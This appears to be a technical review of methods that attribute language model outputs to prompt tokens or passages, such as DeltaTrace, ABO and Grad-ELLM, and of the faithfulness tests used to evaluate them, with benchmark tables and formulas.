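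*Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (2026) compares correct and incorrect reasoning on the same prompts. In the early layers, correct reasoning kept a visible link to the question and to several earlier steps, while incorrect reasoning depended mostly on the steps just before. In the later layers, the final summary of an incorrect solution was only weakly linked to most of the reasoning. This pattern could help users find suspicious solutions, but a weak link to the question may be a symptom of an error rather than its cause.

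### Dividing a measured change among tokens

FlashTrace and CAGE divide up credit, so their scores do not correspond to any change that an analyst can measure. DeltaTrace, which Liang and colleagues introduced in October 2026, starts from a measured change. It runs the model with the same response on two prompts, the original and a version in which an end-of-text marker replaces every token the analyst wants to score. DeltaTrace then divides up the difference in the response's log-probability, $\Delta F$.

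To divide it, DeltaTrace replaces gradients with secant slopes, which are the slopes of straight lines between the values from the two runs. If some operation in the network turns a number $a$ into $h$, the secant slope is

$$\frac{\Delta h}{\Delta a} = \frac{h_1 - h_0}{a_1 - a_0}$$

where 1 marks the original run and 0 marks the masked one. For the levelled-off function $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, but the secant slope between 0 and 2 is 0.5. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the same as Integrated Gradients, without averaging over many points.

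Attention multiplies weights $P$ by values $V$, and both can change between the runs. DeltaTrace splits the effect of their changing together equally between them:

$$\Delta(PV) = \bar P\, \Delta V + \Delta P\, \bar V$$

Here $\bar P$ and $\bar V$ are the averages over the two runs. DeltaTrace has similar rules for the other operations, and it applies them backward through the network, from the response to the prompt. If $m_i$ is the resulting slope for token $i$ and $\Delta e_i$ is the change in its embedding, the token's score is

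$$A_i = m_i \cdot \Delta e_i, \qquad \sum_i A_i = \Delta F$$

A positive score means the token supported the response, and a negative score means the token opposed it. Because the scores are parts of one measured total, a user can add up those of the tokens in a name, sentence or passage.

DeltaTrace's scores add up to the correct total by construction, but the way it divides that total depends on conventions. It splits products equally, so its scores, like AttnLRP's, can depend on the order in which the network multiplies.

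Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with six other methods on the 1,243 examples that Pan and colleagues released. On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best RISE on 10 of 13 tasks and the best MAS on 11. The table compares it with FlashTrace on six tasks. "Evidence found" is the share of the relevant text that ranked in the top 10% of tokens.

| Task | RISE, FlashTrace / DeltaTrace | MAS, FlashTrace / DeltaTrace | Evidence found, FlashTrace / DeltaTrace |
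|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up two keys | 0.068 / 0.072 | 0.163 / 0.118 | 46% / 67% |
| Looking up four keys | 0.113 / 0.145 | 0.194 / 0.201 | 40% / 47% |
| Looking up eight keys | 0.352 / 0.429 | 0.427 / 0.605 | 8% / 14% |
| Finding eight values of one key | 0.183 / 0.116 | 0.248 / 0.172 | 20% / 25% |
| MATH | 0.349 / 0.232 | 0.446 / 0.332 | |
| MoreHopQA | 0.128 / 0.070 | 0.205 / 0.155 | |

DeltaTrace did worse than FlashTrace on RISE in all three tasks that required several keys, and on MAS in two of them. On Qwen3.5-9B, it also did worse on RISE in all three, though it did better on 9 of 13 tasks. It still found more of the evidence than FlashTrace in every multi-key task on both models.

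The results can conflict because the tests measure different things. The evidence count includes only the sentences that contain the requested numbers. In the deletion tests, a method can also score well by finding other text that made the response likely, such as the part of the question that names the keys. The deletion tests also start with a nearly complete prompt, while DeltaTrace compares the complete prompt with one in which every scored token is masked. If tokens interact strongly, DeltaTrace's scores may poorly predict the effects of the first few deletions.

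On HotpotQA, Liang and colleagues counted how often the selected sentences included every supporting fact. With Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace succeeded on 85% of 48 questions and FlashTrace on 75%. The much older AttnLRP succeeded on 88%, one question more than DeltaTrace. With Qwen3.5-9B, DeltaTrace's lead over FlashTrace was larger, at 96% to 58%. DeltaTrace took about as long as FlashTrace with one repetition and used slightly less memory.

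### Explaining the answer or the whole response

These methods answer different questions, so a higher score on a shared test does not make one a replacement for another.

| Method | Usual target | Treatment of the reasoning | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashTrace | The final answer | Passes its credit back for a set number of rounds | Internal |
| CAGE | Any generated sentences | Passes all of its credit back to the prompt | Probability or internal, depending on the base method |
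| AttriCoT | Each step and the answer | Scores each step's direct influence | Probability |
| DeltaTrace | The whole response, including the reasoning | Keeps its words fixed and explains them too | Internal |

The difference between explaining the answer and explaining the whole response follows from the way log-probabilities add up. If $T$ is the reasoning and $O$ the answer,

$$\log p(T, O \mid x) = \log p(T \mid x) + \log p(O \mid x, T)$$

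Suppose deleting the first sentence about Ann's pens lowers the first term by 6 and the second by 0.1. A method that explains the whole response gives the sentence a score of 6.1, which correctly shows that the model used it. But when the reasoning has 2,000 tokens and the answer has five, the first term can easily make up most of the score. An instruction to "think in short numbered steps" affects the wording of every step, so it could score higher than a fact that decided the answer.

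Methods that explain the answer avoid this, but they require specifying which words are the answer. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) describes FlowTracer, which follows attention back from a marked answer. The paper acknowledges that open-ended writing and sequences of tool calls would need a more flexible definition of the target.

Nguyen proposes that a test should use the same target as the scores it evaluates. By that standard, the deletion tests suit DeltaTrace better than FlashTrace, because the tests rescore the reasoning and the answer together. DeltaTrace usually explains both, while FlashTrace begins from the answer alone. DeltaTrace's lower RISE is therefore good evidence that it explains whole responses better, but weaker evidence that it better identifies which prompt words determined the answer.

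None of the four methods tests whether the model would have reached the same answer without a given sentence, because they all keep the original reasoning, and a model given a shorter prompt might reason differently. To test this, an analyst has to delete the sentence, have the model write new reasoning many times, and count how often the answer changes. Wei and colleagues note that this resampling takes significantly more computation than rescoring fixed text. It is also the only one of these approaches available to users of GPT-6 Astra, which returns no log-probabilities.

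## Tests of whether the scores are right

Most tests of attribution scores remove the highest-scoring text and measure how much the model's output changes. Researchers objected to such tests before today's language models existed. Models learn mainly from complete text, so a prompt with words missing may be unlike anything in the training data. The output could then change because the prompt is unfamiliar, even if the missing words contributed little.

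### Prompts unlike the training data

One reply is to retrain the model. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, for classifiers. The analyst scores every training and test input, deletes the highest-scoring features, trains a new model on what remains and measures how far accuracy falls. The new model has learned to work with missing features, so a fall in accuracy should mean that the deleted features carried information. The researchers tried this on an artificial example, using a deliberately bad ranking that put useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy fell only after they had deleted 75% of the features and started on the useful ones.

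ROAR tests a different model from the one that produced the scores, a drawback the paper acknowledges. The new model can learn from clues that the original ignored. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) notes that accuracy after retraining generally rises with the mutual information between the remaining data and the labels. Mutual information measures what any model could learn from the data, which may differ from what the original model used.

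Ordinary ROAR also handles negative scores poorly. It deletes the features with the largest positive scores first and those that counted against the answer last, though the latter can still help a new model identify the class. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) compared three ways of deleting 90% of the features. Ranking features by the absolute size of their scores gave the lowest accuracy, 6% below random deletion. Training a new copy of a large language model for every attribution method and every amount of deletion would rarely be practical.

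Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, dispute the usual form of the objection. They argue that the cause of a change in a single trained model's output is clear, because the analyst altered the input. They are concerned instead that the model never learned how to respond to the altered input. Suppose a classifier learns the sentiment of single words, and an analyst explains its output by replacing the word with a mask marker. Every explanation then depends on the classifier's output for the marker, which never appeared in its training data. That output depends largely on the classifier's settings and random starting values, which users do not expect an explanation to reflect.

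To make incomplete text less unfamiliar to models, Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training text with 50% to 95% of its words removed at random. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on ordinary text by only 0.7 points on average and raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. It also changed the results of faithfulness tests. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, they used random search to find the words whose removal most reduced the model's confidence. Removing those words lowered confidence by 55.8 points in ordinary models and 31.6 points in models trained on incomplete text. Much of the drop in ordinary models may therefore have come from the unfamiliarity of incomplete text, although the extra training could also have taught models to use other clues when some were missing.

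*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) proposes a similar remedy. Masked language models are trained to fill in missing words, usually with only 12% or 15% of the tokens hidden, but a deletion test may hide all of them. Fine-tuning the model with every amount of masking makes its training inputs resemble those in the test. Both remedies require the analyst to train the model before explaining it, which users of a finished commercial model cannot do.

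Analysts can also fill the gaps with natural text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, trained separate editor models to do this. They masked the 10% of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest and had an editor fill the gaps with text suited to a different label. If the model's label did not change, they masked another 10%, up to half of the text. A method did better if the editor could change the label with less masking.

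To test whether the altered texts were unusual, they measured the probability that Gemma-2b, a small language model, assigned to each one. They counted a text as unfamiliar if it was less probable than 99% of the originals. The table shows the range across three attribution methods on sentences from film reviews.

| How the analyst replaced the tokens | Unfamiliar to Gemma fine-tuned for the task | Unfamiliar to the general instruction-following Gemma |
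|---|---|---|
| Editor models | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Blocking attention to the tokens | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| Mask marker | 0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |

The objection is therefore much stronger for general-purpose models than for the fine-tuned classifiers that researchers used to develop many of these tests. A fine-tuned classifier may also be worse at detecting unusual texts. On the general model, the three editors produced similar rankings of the attribution methods, while the rankings from the other replacements often disagreed.

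Even with editors, the attribution methods barely beat random selection on the general model. On the film sentences, the best method had to mask about 41% of the text, compared with about 45% for random selection. On news articles, no method consistently beat random selection. The test also has a weakness, because the editor is given the target label. If it replaces "long" with "dreadful" in a review, the label may change even though "long" had no influence.

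The objection that deletion produces unusual prompts applies less to deleting whole sentences or retrieved passages than to deleting words, because a prompt with nine retrieved passages is as ordinary as one with ten.

Deletion tests can also fail because the model's output depends little on its input. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, masked every word of the input on two classification datasets. This changed fewer than 2% of the labels from Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, which were strongly biased towards particular labels. On one of the datasets, however, masking a few random words changed 12% of Mistral's labels. After Mistral was fine-tuned on the other dataset, masking everything changed 69% of its labels, masking the words ranked highest by gradient saliency changed 50%, and masking random words changed 27%. An analyst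 should check that deleting everything changes the output before using a deletion test to compare attribution methods.

### Planting a fact in irrelevant text

Another way to test attribution is to build a prompt in which the source of the answer is known. *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the "needle in a haystack" test, which measures whether a model can find a fact in a long text. Each prompt contains general instructions, a long irrelevant text, a sentence planted in that text, and a question about the sentence. In one example, the irrelevant text describes a weekend on an island off Maine, and the planted sentence gives "Yin" as the password to the zone of Hagazin. Because the names are invented, the model is unlikely to have learned the answer in training.

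After checking that the model answers correctly, the researchers score every prompt token for its contribution to "Yin". They rescale the scores to sum to 1 and calculate the share that went to relevant text:

$$\text{Hit ratio} = \frac{\text{score of the instructions, planted sentence and question}}{\text{total score}}$$

They tested seven methods on Llama-2-7B: gradient size, gradient times input, attention rollout, TokenSHAP, AT2, TDD and AtMan. TDD tracks how the model's predictions develop from token to token, and AtMan suppresses attention to each token and measures the effect. All seven became much less accurate as the amount of irrelevant text grew. They tested Llama-2-7B only up to 4,000 tokens, so the figures for 10,000 tokens come from two other models, one of them Mistral-7B. The table gives hit ratios for six of the methods and for ABO, the researchers' own method.

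| Method | Llama-2, 1,000 tokens | Llama-2, 4,000 tokens | Mistral, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal score for every token | 7.5% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Gradient size | 11.5% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Gradient times input | 12.2% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| TDD | 15.6% | 3.4% | 4.4% |
| TokenSHAP | 17.7% | 5.2% | 3.7% |
| AtMan | 19.9% | 4.3% | 3.1% |
| AT2 | 21.2% | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| ABO | 41.8% | 18.8% | 15.4% |

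At 10,000 tokens, the six older methods in the table gave more than 94% of the total score to irrelevant text. Even at 1,000 tokens, the best of them gave it 79%. The misplaced score often went to punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of".

The hit ratio counts the instructions and the question as correct, so a method that gave all the credit to the question and none to the planted sentence would score 100%. It also assumes that the irrelevant text has no influence on the answer, although the text's length and position could slightly change the probability of "Yin".

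### Attention bias optimization

Zhang and colleagues based their remedy on a prompt with three contradictory passwords, "Yin", "Vin" and "Kin". The model was most likely to answer "Yin". When they increased attention to the second sentence, the probability of "Vin" rose from about 14% to about 40%, and the model's answer changed. They concluded that a token matters to an answer if increasing attention to it makes that answer more likely.

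Attention bias optimization (ABO) turns this into an attribution method. It adds an adjustable number $\alpha_j$, called a bias, to every attention calculation that involves prompt token $j$, using the same number in all heads and layers:

$$\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + \alpha_j$$

An optimiser then looks for the biases that minimise

$$-\log p(y \mid x, \alpha) + \lambda \sum_j \sigma(\alpha_j)$$

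where $y$ is the answer token, $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term favours extra attention to tokens that support the answer. The second penalises high biases, which should leave only a few. The final biases are the scores.

ABO roughly doubled the best hit ratio among older methods at 1,000 tokens and nearly tripled it at the longest lengths. But at 10,000 tokens it still gave about 85% of the score to irrelevant text. It needs access to the model's internals and a separate optimisation for each example, and its results can vary between runs. The formula may contribute to this variation, because attention weights depend only on differences between the biases, and lowering all the biases by the same amount therefore reduces the penalty without affecting the model. Unless the software prevents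 this, the scores depend partly on when the optimisation stops.

ABO also doesn't measure the effect of deleting a token. If a token already receives nearly as much attention as is useful, raising its bias may have little effect, even if deleting the token would ruin the answer.

### Total score and top ranks

The hit ratio can be misleading for users who look only at the few highest-scoring sentences, as many do. On Mistral, about 72 tokens were relevant at every prompt length. With AT2, the average relevant token scored 3.3 times as much as the average irrelevant one in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, and 8.2 times as much in a prompt of 10,000. The relevant tokens therefore stood out more in the longer prompt, but the hit ratio fell from 20% to 6% because the small scores of thousands of irrelevant tokens add up.

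Small scores on irrelevant tokens are a serious problem for anyone who adds up token scores, as PromptExp does, because a long irrelevant document could easily outrank the sentence that supplied the answer. They matter less to a user who reads the top five sentences, but a few irrelevant tokens with very high scores could still mislead that user.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that depends only on how the scores rank the tokens. They deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from long prompts and measured how often the model still answered questions about the text correctly. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-14B.

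| Method | 10% deleted | 50% deleted | 90% deleted | 95% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal score for every token | 59.0% | 45.5% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Gradient size | 80.5% | 79.6% | 41.0% | 10.1% |
| AT2 | 82.1% | 81.2% | 56.0% | 36.2% |
| ABO | 82.3% | 81.7% | 65.1% | 51.2% |

Gradient size had a hit ratio close to chance on long prompts, yet discarding half the text according to its ranking caused almost no loss. ABO does better only when very little text remains. That advantage is better evidence for ABO than the hit ratio, because a user who wants a short explanation needs the top ranks to be right.

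Another test replaced the highest-ranked token in each of 5,000 neutral prompts with the word "negative". The model's continuations were negative 89.7% of the time when tokens were ranked with ABO and 80.2% with TokenSHAP, compared with 53.6% for the unaltered prompts. Much of the increase presumably came from the inserted word itself, so the gap between the methods is more informative than the total increase.

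### Controlling how much text remains

Some tests avoid all-or-nothing deletion by treating each score as a probability. If a token has a score of 0.8, the 2024 metric Soft-NS gives it an 80% chance of being kept, while its counterpart Soft-NC gives it an 80% chance of being removed. A method does well if the output barely changes under Soft-NS and changes a lot under Soft-NC.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found that these metrics depend on the size of the scores as well as their quality. A method that gives higher scores keeps more words in the first test, so the output stays closer to the original. The table shows the paper's results for Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews.

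| Method | Average number of words kept | Soft-NS, higher is better |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM, their own method | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores came second of the eight methods they compared, simply because they kept the most words.

The solution is to make every method keep the same amount of text. Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores $s_1, \dots, s_m$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that their average equals a target $\pi$:

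$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Suppose one method gives four words scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.81, 0.25, 0.16 and 0.04. The first keeps 2 words on average and the second 1.26. But the second set is the first set squared, so both methods get identical results after the correction. The researchers repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95% and summarise the results as the area under the curve.

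With the correction, random scores fell to last of nine methods on the same film reviews for both Llama and Mistral. Value Zeroing, which had been last, came first for one model and second for the other. No method led consistently on the corrected version of Soft-NS.

The corrected version of Soft-NC is less convincing. Averaged over five datasets, random scores still beat three methods on one model (attention, Value Zeroing and ReAGent) and two on the other (gradient saliency and gradient times input). Grad-ELLM had the best average on both models, but on one of them it would have come fourth without BoolQ, where Soft-NC values were several times larger than on the other datasets. Huang and Chan also used the corrected metrics to choose how many layers Grad-ELLM should combine for each dataset and model, which gave it an advantage in the comparison.

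Huang and Chan acknowledge that Grad-ELLM suits their metrics because it spreads its scores over many words. In a test that restored 5% of the tokens at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, Grad-ELLM came seventh of nine on both models. They also found that most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the text was kept or removed, so the metrics are of little use for judging an explanation of a few words.

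### Knowledge the model already has

A planted password tests attribution when the model cannot know the answer in advance. Trinh and colleagues tested the case where the model may already know it. To control what the model knew, they fine-tuned three open models on a collection of cybersecurity documents and compared each with its original version.

Their dataset, WMDP-Cyber++, has 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. Each question comes with six passages, three from the documents used for fine-tuning and three from other documents. GPT-4o helped choose the passages and then combined them into one smooth text, so that neither order nor style would reveal which passages came from the fine-tuning documents. The researchers tested ContextCite, TokenShapley, AttriBoT and TracLLM on Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B.

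They first measured whether the top-ranked passages helped the original model answer correctly. If $U$ is the share of the context's benefit that remains when the model sees only the top passages, and $I$ is the share it loses when they are deleted, the score is

$$\sqrt{U \times I}$$

TracLLM did best in seven of nine comparisons. With Qwen3 32B, the three passages it ranked highest gave the full benefit of the context on their own, but deleting them removed only 44% of that benefit because the other three passages also helped. Together, these two results gave TracLLM a score of 0.66.

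Trinh and colleagues next compared each method's rankings before and after fine-tuning, using a measure that gives most weight to the top places and equals 1 for identical rankings. The results ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Two unrelated rankings of six passages would average about 0.3, so the lowest results were barely better than chance. They conclude that the scores depend on what the model has already learned. Some of the disagreement could have other causes, since fine-tuning changes a model in many ways and some of the methods use random samples. Fine-tuning on unrelated documents would show how much of the disagreement comes from these other causes.

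Finally, they tested whether the scores could separate new information from stored knowledge. They used only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without any passages and the original model could not. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, they labelled a passage as new information if it had more than an equal share of the total score, and as stored knowledge otherwise. For ContextCite and TracLLM, they compared the scores with how well the model could produce the response without any context. Every method was right about half the time, as guessing would be. The best result was 52%, from TokenShapley on Llama 3 8B.

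Trinh and colleagues hold that a faithful method should rank a supporting passage equally high whether or not the model already knows its content. This is arguably the wrong test for scores meant to predict what deleting the text would change. If deleting a passage lowers the log-probability of the answer by 3.0 before fine-tuning and by 0.1 afterwards, both leave-one-out scores are correct, because the fine-tuned model no longer needs the passage.

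A passage can score near zero because it is irrelevant or because the model already learned its content in training, and a user cannot tell which from the score alone.

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal vectors, to tell whether an answer came from the prompt or from memory. To create examples, they first tested whether a model could name a person, place or thing without seeing a Wikipedia passage about it. They removed the name from the passage if the model could, so it had to rely on memory, and otherwise left the name in, so the model had to get it from the passage.

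The best simple probe takes a weighted average of the vectors from every layer and applies logistic regression. Its F1 scores on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B were 0.91 to 0.96. Classifiers given only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.68, so surface clues explain only some of the probe's success. Without further training, the probe was also 92% to more than 99% accurate on two other question-answering datasets.

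A harder test used questions the model could already answer from memory and placed the correct answer in an unrelated passage. The probe's result fell to 0.72, and a more complex probe's fell to 0.54, which is close to chance. When the answer was available from both a relevant passage and the model's memory, the probe classified 87% of answers as coming from the passage. Brink and colleagues take this to show that models tend to use the prompt over memory. It could also mean that the probe partly detects whether the answer appears in the prompt, and there is no independent record of which source the model used.

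The probe could help interpret the attribution scores. If a passage scores near zero but the probe indicates that the answer came from the prompt, the passage may be redundant rather than irrelevant. However, the probe does not identify which passage the answer came from, and the method requires a separate probe for each model and access to the model's internals. The probe works best when the answer is a name or another short, factual phrase.

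### What each test rewards

Each test gives some methods an advantage before anyone runs it.

| Test | What produces a good result | Methods with an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability drop for the top unit | Finding the most damaging single deletion | Leave-one-out and its approximations, such as AttriBoT |
| Linear datamodeling score | Scores whose sums predict random ablations | ContextCite |
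| Infilling | Finding words that an editor can rewrite to change the label | Methods that select words closely tied to the label |
| Hit ratio | A low total score for irrelevant text | Methods that push most scores towards zero, such as ABO |
| Original Soft-NS | High scores on average | Methods that spread credit widely, including random scores |
| Soft-NS and Soft-NC with controlled retention | Scores in sensible proportion across the whole prompt | Methods with graded scores, such as Grad-ELLM |
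| Ranking consistency after fine-tuning | Rankings that ignore what the model has learned | Methods that do not use the response's probability, such as TokenShapley |

Ranking passages by the words they share with the question would get a perfect score on the last test, consistency, because it does not involve the model. Trinh and colleagues therefore combine consistency with their measure of whether the top passages help the model answer.

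Their results on the two standard checks mostly follow the expected pattern. ContextCite had the highest linear datamodeling score in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets, and AttriBoT had the largest top-unit drop in six. The three exceptions were all on Llama 3 8B, where the drop on TyDi QA was 64.2 for ContextCite and 38.9 for AttriBoT. No method can produce a larger top-unit drop than exact leave-one-out when both score the same units, so AttriBoT must have missed the most influential text because of its approximations or some difference in how the researchers ran the two methods.
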